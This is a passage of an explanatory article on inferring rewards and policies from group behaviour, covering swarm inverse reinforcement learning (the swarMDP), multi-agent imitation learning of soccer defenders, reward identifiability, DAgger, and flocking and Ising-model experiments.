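# Inferring group behaviour from observation: inverse reinforcement learning in swarms and imitation learning of coordinated teams

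## What can be inferred from watching a group act?

Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning are machine learning methods that use records of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for situations, that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or nearly so. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the behaviour, with or without inferring a reward function. Most early work dealt with a single actor, such as one driver or one robot arm. Flocks, robot swarms and sports teams are harder because what each member does depends on what the others do.

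In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) looked for a single reward function that explains how every member of a swarm moves. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) trained models to defend like professional soccer players, using tracking data that did not label which position each player was playing.

In a soccer match, the left back, who guards the left side of the defence, runs forward to challenge for the ball. The centre back next to her slides left into the gap. A recording would look the same whether the centre back wants to reach a position on the left, is trying to keep the distances between defenders even, is following a drill in which somebody always covers for the left back, or wants her team not to concede.

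### Rewards behind behaviour

The standard model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, where the players and the ball are), a set of actions (run left, hold, step up), and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R(s)$ attaches a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the play got there. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and its value from a state is the reward it can expect to collect from there on:

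$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R(s_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for such a policy when the reward is known.

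IRL works backwards, from behaviour to reward. Šošić and colleagues point out that most IRL methods share one loop. The program starts with a guess at the reward. It finds the best policy for that guess (policy update), works out how much reward this policy would collect (value estimation), then compares the result with the demonstrations (the recorded trajectories) and changes the guess (reward update). If the guessed reward produces a centre back who stays in the middle while the recorded one slides left, the next guess should give sliding left a higher reward. The loop takes a lot of computation because each pass contains a complete reinforcement learning problem, though *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later methods that need only partial policy updates.

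The larger problem is that many rewards fit the same observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes. First, if the reward is the same in every state, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Second, a reward that fits will still fit if it is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it. Third, rewards that differ in other ways may make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment where the group was observed.

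The algebra behind this is short. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Write $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ for the matrix when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

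The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the values of all the states, so the condition requires that no switch to another action leads, on average, to better states. These constraints are linear, and the rewards that satisfy them fill a whole region, called the feasible reward set, which always includes $R = 0$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

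Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square, x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, which it passes through whenever that adds no steps. If an experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead, the observer learns that y carries a reward and something about its size. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the highest reward was 10, even the most accurate estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for some square. An experimenter who could redesign the environment at will could do far better, with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, although the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them would remain unknown. An observer who has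 only recordings of soccer matches cannot run such experiments.

IRL methods therefore add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell favour rewards under which the observed action beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalise large rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods that keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes taking the reward that most separates the demonstrators from some policy known to be much worse, which excludes a constant reward because it does not separate them at all. These approaches are all reasonable, but they are assumptions, so the inferred reward depends on the rule as well as the recordings. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*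 (2022) recommends describing the remaining ambiguity instead of assuming it away.

### Copying without a reward

Anyone who only wants to imitate the centre back doesn't need to infer her reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats the recordings as a table of states and the actions the expert took in them, then fits a policy to the table by ordinary supervised learning. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever supplied the demonstrations, skilled or not.) If the centre back was badly positioned throughout the recordings, the copy will be too. IRL has a similar problem, because a method that assumes the expert acts optimally will treat her mistakes as preferences.

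However good the expert is, cloning has a weakness, because the table covers only states that the expert reached. Suppose the copy arrives a metre too far right. The real centre back was never in that spot at that moment, so the copy has to guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the recorded states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in states like those in the recordings and acts for $T$ steps, it has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake on each step. After that mistake it may go wrong on every remaining step, up to $T$ of them, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about $T^2\varepsilon$. In ten seconds of play with ten decisions a second and an error rate of 1 per cent, the copy would make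 one mistake on average if errors did not lead to further errors. The bound allows all hundred decisions to be wrong.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and write down the states it gets itself into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
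4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything, and return to step 2.

DAgger was tested on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because good laps are similar and contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one.

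DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length $T$. This advantage disappears if a single mistake is fatal, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

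The older bound does not settle how badly cloning performs in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with a different training loss (the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability a policy gives to the expert's action), cloning's losses also grow only linearly with the length of the task, provided the expert is deterministic and applies one rule throughout. Interactive methods like DAgger cannot then do better without further assumptions about the policies under consideration. The result rests mainly on the assumption that the set of policies the program can learn contains the expert's own, which is hard to satisfy when the expert is a human defender and the program's data are dots on a pitch. For continuous movement, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites proof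 that errors can grow exponentially, whatever the learning procedure.

DAgger also needs an expert it can query. Nobody can ask a recorded player what she would have done from a position she never took up, so Le and colleagues had to find a way to train their soccer models without such answers.

### When teammates react

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to several agents. All agents act at once, and the next state depends on their joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ through $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Each agent $i$ has its own reward $R_i(s, a)$. The agents' policies together form the joint policy.

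Real players do not see the whole pitch. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual model for a team in this position, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The agents share a single reward, but each has to act on only its own history of local observations and actions. This makes the problem much harder. With two possible observations, two actions and five steps, an agent can face 31 observation histories and so has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about two billion. A pair of agents has more than four billion billion joint policies. IRL has to solve a problem of this kind on every iteration, so any method for large groups has to simplify it drastically.

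"Optimal" also stops being a property of one agent's behaviour. Whether sliding left is a good idea depends on whether the left back has gone. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. With $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, the condition is

$$V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) \geq V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

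for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$. This is weaker than being the best the team can do. Say that two defenders score 2 each if both press the ball, 1 each if both hold back, and 0 if one presses alone. Holding back together is an equilibrium, since whoever presses alone drops from 1 to 0, and yet pressing together would suit both of them better. An observer who mistook the equilibrium for the team's optimum would rank the two options the wrong way round.

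An observer can sometimes avoid all this by studying the centre back alone and treating the left back as part of the environment. This works if the left back follows a fixed policy, because the observer can fold that policy into the transition probabilities, and the centre back then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The left back can still react to everything she sees, as long as her way of reacting stays the same.

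Training a copy of the centre back commonly goes wrong in three ways. The crudest mistake is to leave the left back out of the state. The centre back's slide then looks like a preference for the left side, and the copy will drift left even when the left back hasn't gone forward. A subtler mistake is to train the copy against a playback of the left back's recorded run. If the centre back had been late, the real left back might have held her position, but the playback goes forward regardless. The third problem arises when both players learn at the same time, because each one's environment changes whenever the other's policy does. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among the basic difficulties of learning in teams.

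In imitation learning, the same difficulty makes errors multiply. Le and colleagues note that each copied player has to cope with its own mistakes and the imperfect predictions of all the other copies. If ten copies each err independently on 1 per cent of steps, at least one errs on nearly 10 per cent of steps, and the others must then respond to a situation that may not be in their data.

### Four things one might infer

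An observer of the two defenders could be trying to learn quite different things, and much of the confusion about "learning what a group wants" comes from failing to distinguish them.

One target of inference is each member's own reward. In football, for example, the observer can model play as a Markov game and estimate what the left back gains from pressing and what the centre back gains from covering, without assuming that their rewards are the same. This approach suits groups whose members may have conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car sharing the road with a driver who is urgently trying to cross several lanes. It helps everyone if the car's software can work out what that driver is trying to do.

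An observer can also infer a single local reward function that all members share. It is local because each agent's reward depends only on its own observation, for instance on how closely its direction matches that of its neighbours. Agents can therefore receive different rewards under the same function. Šošić and colleagues infer this kind of function within a model of interchangeable agents that they call the swarMDP. The model suits starlings better than soccer teams, because a goalkeeper and a striker are not interchangeable.

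A third target is the structure of coordination together with the joint policy, meaning who covers for whom and how each position behaves. Le and colleagues infer both by sorting recorded trajectories into hidden roles, such as left defender, and learning a policy for each role. Their method does not recover a reward, so the trained model may move the centre back left at the right moment in play after play without estimating what the move is worth to her or her team.

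The last is a goal of the group as a whole, such as keeping the ball out of the net. A Dec-POMDP stipulates such a goal as the team reward, but neither of the 2017 methods infers one from behaviour. A shared local reward is no substitute for a group goal, because a flock can turn together while each bird's reward concerns only its nearest neighbours. Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that little is understood about when and how an objective for the whole system can be translated into local rules.

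## How does swarm inverse reinforcement learning reduce many agents to one?

For a large group, every pass of the IRL loop would require searching an enormous number of joint policies. Šošić and colleagues make the search manageable by considering only swarms, in which every member has the same policy and reward function. A program then has only one of each to learn, whatever the size of the swarm.

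Šošić and colleagues also keep as much of single-agent IRL as they can. Updating the reward estimate requires only the recorded behaviour and the value of the current policy, regardless of the number of agents. They therefore take this step from earlier work and develop new procedures only for finding a policy and estimating its value. Other IRL methods can be used in the same framework, which *Learning Models of Behavior From Demonstration and Through Interaction* (Šošić, 2018) describes as a meta learning algorithm.

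### Interchangeable agents with a limited view

This method defines a swarm as a collection of agents with two properties, homogeneity and locality. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same dynamics, freedom of movement and sensing abilities, so any two are interchangeable. Locality means that each agent observes only what is within its range, so its decisions depend on its neighbourhood rather than the whole swarm.

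The model begins with a single "swarming agent", which has five parts:

$$\mathbb{A} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, R, \pi)$$

For a starling, the local states $\mathcal{S}$ could be its possible positions and headings. The observations $\mathcal{O}$ could be the angles between its heading and the average heading of its neighbours, and the actions $\mathcal{A}$ could be turns of various sizes. The reward function $R: \mathcal{O} \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each observation, and the policy $\pi: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{A}$ assigns an action to each. The policy has no memory or randomness, but Šošić and colleagues say that extending the method to policies with memory would be straightforward.

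An agent in this model doesn't even have access to its own local state. If a starling observes only relative headings, its policy and reward can't depend on which way is north. As a result, a simulated flock that learned from recordings can travel in a different direction from the recorded flock, as a video on Šošić and colleagues' project page shows.

The full swarMDP is the tuple $(N, \mathbb{A}, T, \xi)$, where $N$ is the number of copies of the agent $\mathbb{A}$, $T$ is the transition model and $\xi$ is the observation model. If the swarm is in state $s = (s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(N)})$ and the agents take the joint action $a$, then $T(\tilde{s} \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the swarm moves to $\tilde{s}$. In state $s$, agent $n$ observes $\xi^{(n)}(s)$. A Dec-POMDP could describe the same system, but it would allow a separate policy for every agent instead of the single policy that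 all agents share in a swarMDP.

Members that are copies of the same agent are still not interchangeable if $T$ or $\xi$ depends on which member is which. For example, in a flock of three, bird 1 is 30 degrees off the average heading, bird 2 is aligned with it, and bird 3 is 30 degrees off in the other direction, so their observations are $(30, 0, -30)$. If birds 1 and 2 exchange positions and headings, the observations have to become $(0, 30, -30)$, since each bird should see what the other saw from that spot. If bird 1 had sharper eyes than the others, bird 2 would see something else from bird 1's old place, and the flock would not be homogeneous.

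The same must hold for what happens next. If $\sigma$ stands for any reordering of the agents, the two conditions are

$$\xi(\sigma(s)) = \sigma(\xi(s)), \qquad T(\sigma(\tilde{s}) \mid \sigma(s), \sigma(a)) = T(\tilde{s} \mid s, a)$$

A flock whose members always follow bird 1 would violate the condition on $T$, because the others would not follow bird 2 if it took bird 1's place.

Later work on identical robots uses closely related conditions, for example to model humanoid robots that move and handle objects together in *MASkillBlender* (2026). Other parts of the swarMDP have proved easier to change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann, 2018) uses a stochastic policy and a reward that depends on the state and actions of the whole swarm. This suits engineers who already know what task they want a swarm to perform. The original model uses a local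 reward because it is meant to explain a swarm's behaviour by what each member can observe.

### Why the same observation has the same value for everyone

The private value of agent $n$ is the discounted reward it can expect from a swarm state onwards if all agents, including itself, follow $\pi$:

$$V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_t^{(n)} + \gamma\, r_{t+1}^{(n)} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2}^{(n)} + \cdots \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

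Here $r_t^{(n)} = R(\xi^{(n)}(s_t))$ is the reward that agent $n$ receives at step $t$. A Bellman equation splits the private value into the reward now and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi) = R(\xi^{(n)}(s)) + \gamma \sum_{\tilde{s}} P(\tilde{s} \mid s, \pi)\, V^{(n)}(\tilde{s} \mid \pi)$$

Here $P(\tilde{s} \mid s, \pi)$ is the probability of the next swarm state when every agent follows $\pi$, so one bird's private value depends on how all the others fly. Private values also differ within a flock. A bird at the edge might expect a total reward of 5 while a bird in the middle expects 8, even though both have the same reward function.

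No bird could plan with these numbers, because it would have to know the state of the whole flock. Šošić and colleagues therefore define a local value, which averages the private value over all the swarm states that agent $n$ could be in, given that it observes $o$ at time $t$:

$$V_t^{(n)}(o \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P_t(s \mid o^{(n)} = o,\, \pi)}\left[V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi)\right]$$

Their Proposition 1 shows that this local value is the same function for every agent if the starting distribution is symmetric across agents. In the proof, $\sigma$ swaps the local states of any two agents, here 1 and 2.

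Agent 1 observes in $s$ exactly what agent 2 observes in $\sigma(s)$, so they collect the same reward in those two situations. The rest of the swarm responds in the same way too. Because $T$ does not favour anyone and all agents follow the same policy, $P(\tilde{s} \mid s, \pi) = P(\sigma(\tilde{s}) \mid \sigma(s), \pi)$. The two futures therefore match step by step, with the agents' labels exchanged, and

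$$V^{(1)}(s \mid \pi) = V^{(2)}(\sigma(s) \mid \pi)$$

The proof then turns to how likely these situations are. If the swarm is as likely to start in $s$ as in $\sigma(s)$, the symmetric dynamics preserve this balance at every later time. It follows that when agent 1 observes $o$, the probability of $s$ equals the probability of $\sigma(s)$ when agent 2 observes $o$:

$$P_t(s \mid o^{(1)} = o, \pi) = P_t(\sigma(s) \mid o^{(2)} = o, \pi)$$

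Agent 1's local value is the sum of its private values, each multiplied by its probability. Every product in this sum also occurs in agent 2's sum, at the exchanged state, so the two sums are equal. Since the choice of agents was arbitrary, the same holds for any two agents in the swarm.

Suppose a bird that observes it is 10 degrees off is equally likely to be at the edge or in the middle. With the values above, its expected value is $(5 + 8)/2 = 6.5$, whichever bird it is. Without the symmetric start, bird 1 might always start at the edge and bird 2 in the middle, so the same observation could at first be worth 5 to bird 1 and 8 to bird 2.

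Local values can still change over time, because the value of being 10 degrees off depends on whether the flock is scattered or orderly. The proposition's other part gives conditions under which they settle on a fixed function $V(o \mid \pi)$. The swarm's state has to converge almost surely (with probability 1) to a limit, and the value function has to be bounded and continuous almost everywhere. Taken literally, the first condition excludes a flock that keeps flying, since its positions never stop changing. In a model with finitely many states, however, it would be enough for the state probabilities to settle, at least for observations that remain possible in the long run.

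### Responding to a field that the swarm creates

Proposition 1 lets a program evaluate a given policy from the viewpoint of a single agent. Finding a good policy is harder, because any change to the shared policy also changes how every other agent behaves.

Let $Q^{(n)}(s, a \mid \pi)$ be the value to agent $n$ of taking action $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$, while all the others follow $\pi$ throughout. Averaging over the possible swarm states, as before, gives a local Q-function that is the same for all agents. In the long run it becomes $Q(o, a \mid \pi)$. Šošić and colleagues interpret this as the value of an action to a generic agent in a stationary field, where the field is the steady behaviour of a swarm that follows $\pi$. The agent's best response is the action with the highest value in that field:

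$$\pi_R(o \mid \pi) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(o, a \mid \pi)$$

Imagine that every starling turns halfway towards the average heading of its neighbours. In such a flock, a single starling might do better by turning all the way. The program then gives the new rule to every bird, which produces a different flock, and works out the best response again. It has finished when the best response to the swarm is the rule that the swarm already follows:

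$$\pi_R(o \mid \pi^*) = \pi^*(o)$$

At this fixed point, no bird can gain by being the only one to change its policy, so the shared policy is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, one in which all agents use the same policy. Mean-field games, which model very large populations, use a similar fixed point.

The agents therefore still depend on one another in two ways. The transition model takes the joint action of the whole swarm, and each agent faces a field that depends on what the others do. Only the reward function and the policy are common to all agents. If a program treated the field as fixed, it would compute how one bird should fly in the existing flock. Applying that rule to every bird would change the flock, so the field would no longer be the one used to compute the rule.

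Agents with the same reward function can still have conflicting interests. Suppose that birds receive a reward for having neighbours on every side. A bird that pushes into the middle may force another out to the edge, but that loss does not affect the first bird's best response. A swarm can be in equilibrium even though a different shared policy would be better for every member, as with the two defenders who both hold back.

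A deterministic equilibrium may not exist. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The taxis score 2 if they split up and 1 if they go to the same place. When both see the same thing and follow the same deterministic rule, they go to the same place, and either would gain by switching. The best-response loop would then alternate forever between sending both taxis home and sending both to work. If the rule can include a coin toss, there is an equilibrium in which each taxi chooses at random, but the average score is 1.5, below the 2 they could get with different rules.

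Starlings that follow the same rule can still behave differently because they usually see different things. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) prove in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* that, under permutation conditions like those of the swarMDP, a shared policy can do as well as any collection of separate policies. Their theorem also requires that each agent sees the complete state from its own position and that the agents maximise their average reward. Swarming agents have only a partial view and respond to their own rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

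Chen and colleagues also discuss a game from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) in which the agents score only if the first half of them choose 0 and the rest choose 1. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, but ten agents that share a policy and have no information about which half they are in succeed less than once in 500 attempts. Their chance of success falls exponentially as the group grows.

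*Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) cites a proof that shared policies become approximately optimal as a team grows, even when its members have only noisy observations. The proof assumes that agents affect one another through the average of everyone's states and actions. A starling that reacts to only a handful of neighbours doesn't fit that assumption, so the proof does not establish how much a swarMDP loses by requiring all agents to share one policy.

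### Training with explorers

Running the best-response loop exactly as described would be slow, because the swarm would have to settle after every change of policy. The loop would also require the values of actions that the current policy never takes. Heterogeneous Q-learning addresses both problems by letting the agents behave differently from one another during training.

All agents share one table, $\hat{Q}(o, a)$, with an estimated value for every combination of observation and action. The program repeats the following steps:

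1. Divide the swarm into a greedy set and an exploring set. A number called the temperature determines what fraction of the agents explore.
2. Let each greedy agent take the action with the highest value in the table for its current observation, and let each explorer act at random.
3. Move the whole swarm forward one step and collect each agent's reward.
4. Update the table with the experience of every agent, one after another.
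5. Lower the temperature and the learning rate.

The update is the ordinary one from Q-learning. If an agent observed $o$, took action $a$, received the reward $r$ and then observed $o'$, the program changes the table's entry for $o$ and $a$ to

$$\hat{Q}(o, a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(o', a') - \hat{Q}(o, a)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far new experience replaces the old estimate. Suppose the table holds 4 for some action, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best entry for its next observation is 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the entry moves halfway there, to 5.2. A swarm of 200 agents supplies 200 such updates at every step.

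In Šošić and colleagues' simulations, half of the agents explore at first and the learning rate starts close to 1. The share of explorers and the learning rate then both fall along a quadratic curve, reaching zero after 200 iterations. The high initial learning rate lets later experience overwrite the values stored in the table while the swarm was still disordered, so the program can update the policy without waiting for the swarm to settle each time.

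Dividing the swarm also produces situations that would hardly ever arise if every bird explored a little. If each bird acted at random on 5 per cent of steps, independently of the others, the chance that a particular bird would do so ten times in a row while its eight neighbours followed the learned rule throughout would be less than two in a million billion. If instead 5 per cent of the birds explored for all ten steps and the rest not at all, the chance that a particular bird would be an explorer with eight non-exploring neighbours would be about 3 per cent. The shared table can then acquire useful values for cases where one bird is out of line in an otherwise orderly flock, both for that bird and for those around it. Without these values, the flock would have the same weakness as a driving policy cloned from demonstrations that include no recoveries from mistakes.

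Šošić and colleagues have no proof that the procedure converges. The standard proof for Q-learning applies to a single agent that observes the full state of an environment with fixed rules. An agent in a swarm observes only part of the state, and the other agents' behaviour changes as the table changes. The researchers report that the algorithm converged in all their simulations and produced policies that performed nearly as well as the expert system. The performance is more informative than the convergence, because a learning rate of zero would freeze the table whether or not it had reached an equilibrium.

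### From the whole swarm's behaviour to a new reward

Once it has a policy, the program must compare the simulated swarm with the recorded one. Šošić and colleagues base the comparison on a global value, which is the private value averaged over all possible starting states:

$$V_{|\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0(s)}\left[V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi)\right]$$

Because the start is symmetric, this number is the same for every agent $n$, so it describes the whole system. But it is still the expected return of one typical agent, not a score for a group goal.

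Any agent's trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of the global value, and the average over all $N$ agents gives a more accurate one. If the trajectories of 200 birds were independent, averaging them would cut the typical error by a factor of about 14. Birds in a flock influence one another, so the gain is smaller. With an average correlation of 0.05 between the birds' returns, 200 trajectories would reduce the error about as much as 18 independent ones. The benefit of a large swarm therefore depends on most of its members being only weakly dependent on one another. Šošić and colleagues argue that this is typical of swarms, because agents interact locally and the dependence between two agents weakens as the number of links between them grows.

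To turn this comparison into a reward, they use a method from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the observation, $R(o) = w^\top \phi(o)$. The features might record which of several ranges a bird's misalignment falls into, in which case each weight is simply the reward for being in that range. What matters about a policy is then how much of each feature it produces over time, with later steps counting for less. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. For a swarm, the program estimates them from a single run by averaging over all the agents, with $o_t^{(n)}$ for what agent $n$ observes at step $t$:

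$$\hat{\mu}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\phi(o_0^{(n)}) + \gamma\, \phi(o_1^{(n)}) + \gamma^2 \phi(o_2^{(n)}) + \cdots\right)$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. A policy with the same feature expectations $\mu$ as the expert therefore has the same value as the expert's policy under any weights $w$.

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gets more out of each recording by using symmetry in space rather than the interchangeability of agents. If rotating the positions of a group of pursuers should simply rotate their movements, a recording of a chase to the north can be rotated to give one of a chase to the east. With $n$ rotations and $n$ reflections, each recording yields $2n$ versions. Tian and colleagues prove that adding these versions never increases the worst-case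 bound on the error in the inferred reward, although their proposition does not guarantee that the bound gets smaller.

The max-margin update chooses new weights by looking for a reward under which the expert beats every policy that the program has found so far:

$$w^{\{i+1\}} = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 \leq 1} \; \min_{j \in \{1, \dots, i\}} \; w^\top(\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations and $\mu^{(j)}$ is those of the $j$-th learned policy. For any candidate $w$, the minimum occurs at the learned policy with the highest value under $w$. The program chooses the weights that maximize the margin, which is the expert's value minus that policy's value. Without the limit on the length of $w$, the program could increase any positive margin just by scaling up the rewards.

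Suppose there are three features, for birds that are well aligned, slightly off and badly off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted time in the three conditions adds up to 10. The recorded flock has feature expectations of $(8, 1.5, 0.5)$, and the first learned policy, which is close to random, has $(2, 3, 5)$. The difference is $(6, -1.5, -4.5)$. With only one rival, the best weights point in this direction, and scaling them to length 1 gives rewards of about $0.78$, $-0.20$ and $-0.59$. The program trains a swarm on this new reward, measures its feature expectations and adds it to the list of rivals. If the new swarm is more strictly aligned than the recorded flock, a reward that simply favours alignment will no longer give the recorded flock the higher score, and the weights have to change again.

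In the single-agent case, Abbeel and Ng prove that the margin falls below any chosen threshold $\varepsilon$ after a limited number of rounds. At least one of the learned policies then earns within $\varepsilon$ of what the expert earns, whatever the expert's true weights are. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it is only approximately such a sum, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the method need not recover the expert's actual reward.

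Abbeel and Ng's proof also assumes that the program can find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for each new set of weights. Heterogeneous Q-learning is designed to find an equilibrium, which may yield far less reward than the best shared policy. If the resulting swarm trails the expert by at least the current margin, adding it to the list leaves the weights unchanged, and the loop can stall even when some shared policy would match the recorded swarm perfectly. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to swarms, and only experiments can show how well the combined method works.

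## What did the swarm experiments recover, and what did they leave open?

Šošić and colleagues tested their method on two models from physics, one of flocking and one of magnetism, in which every agent follows a known rule. They simulated each model, gave the trajectories to their program as expert demonstrations, and checked whether it could find a reward function that made a new swarm behave the same way.

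### Flocking particles

The Vicsek model is a minimal model of flocking in which particles move at a constant speed and adopt the average heading of their neighbours. Šošić and colleagues put 200 particles in a square with sides of length 1, where a particle that crosses one edge re-enters from the opposite one. At each step, particle $n$ changes its heading $\theta^{(n)}$ to

$$\theta_{t+1}^{(n)} = \langle \theta_t^{(n)} \rangle_{\rho} + \Delta\theta_t^{(n)}$$

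The first term is the average heading of all particles within the interaction radius $\rho = 0.1$, including particle $n$ itself. The second is a random error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The particle moves a distance of 0.1 at each step. In an evenly spread swarm, a particle has about six others within its radius.

The program received one recording of all 200 particles, which started with random positions and headings. Its own agents observed only their misalignment, the angle between their heading and the local average, sorted into 36 intervals of 10 degrees. They had 13 actions, turning by up to 60 degrees either way in steps of 10. The reward function had 36 weights, one for each interval. The discount factor was 0.9, and each round of heterogeneous Q-learning ran for 200 iterations.

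The learned reward, averaged over 100 repetitions of the experiment, was higher for agents close to the local average than for badly misaligned ones. Swarms trained on it resembled the expert both while they were lining up and afterwards. For a numerical comparison, the researchers used the order parameter, which adds up the particles' velocities $v_t^{(n)}$ and divides the length of the result by its maximum, with $v$ for the common speed:

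$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_t^{(n)}\right|$$

The alignment measure equals 1 when all particles move in the same direction and is around 0.07 for 200 random headings. The expert swarm was the most aligned, followed in order by swarms trained with the full method, swarms for which the program estimated the feature expectations from just one particle, swarms trained on a hand-made reward, and swarms with random policies.

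The order parameter measures how orderly a swarm is, so a swarm that aligned more strictly than the expert would score higher despite being a worse copy. In this experiment, all the other swarms scored below the expert, so a higher score did mean a closer match, at least on this measure.

The hand-made reward was positive only when a particle's heading was within 5 degrees of the local average. Because of the random errors, even a particle that steers perfectly in an aligned flock would earn it on only about four steps in ten. A particle 20 degrees off gets the same immediate reward as one flying the wrong way. The learned reward may have done better simply because it gave the program more to learn from in 200 iterations, so its higher score is weak evidence that it describes the particles' behaviour more accurately.

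Using all 200 particles instead of one improved the results considerably, even though particles that influence one another provide less information than independent ones. Discounting helps to explain the improvement, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight in the feature expectations. A single particle can visit at most ten of the 36 intervals in that time, and its starting position and heading largely determine which ones. The whole swarm starts with an average of five or six particles in each interval, and their headings are independent at the start, so the pooled data are most varied in the early steps, which are weighted most heavily.

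Šošić and colleagues measured how strongly the particles depend on one another later in a run. From 10,000 simulated runs, they calculated the uncertainty coefficient, the share of the uncertainty about one particle's heading that knowing another's removes. The coefficient fell as the number of links separating two particles grew. It was larger at an interaction radius of 0.125, where an evenly spread particle has about ten neighbours, than at 0.05, where it has fewer than two. At larger radii, even particles with no current chain of links between them depended on each other, since they may have been connected earlier.

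### Atoms that follow the majority

Physicists use the Ising model to study magnetism. In Šošić and colleagues' version, 10,000 atoms sit on a 100-by-100 grid, and each has a spin that points up or down. Each atom observes how many of the 24 others in the 5-by-5 block around it have the opposite spin, and can then keep or flip its own. The expert rule is a majority vote, so an atom flips if more than 12 of these neighbours have the opposite spin. The energy of the system is the sum of these opposite-spin counts over all atoms. It is zero when all spins match and averages about 12 per atom when they are random.

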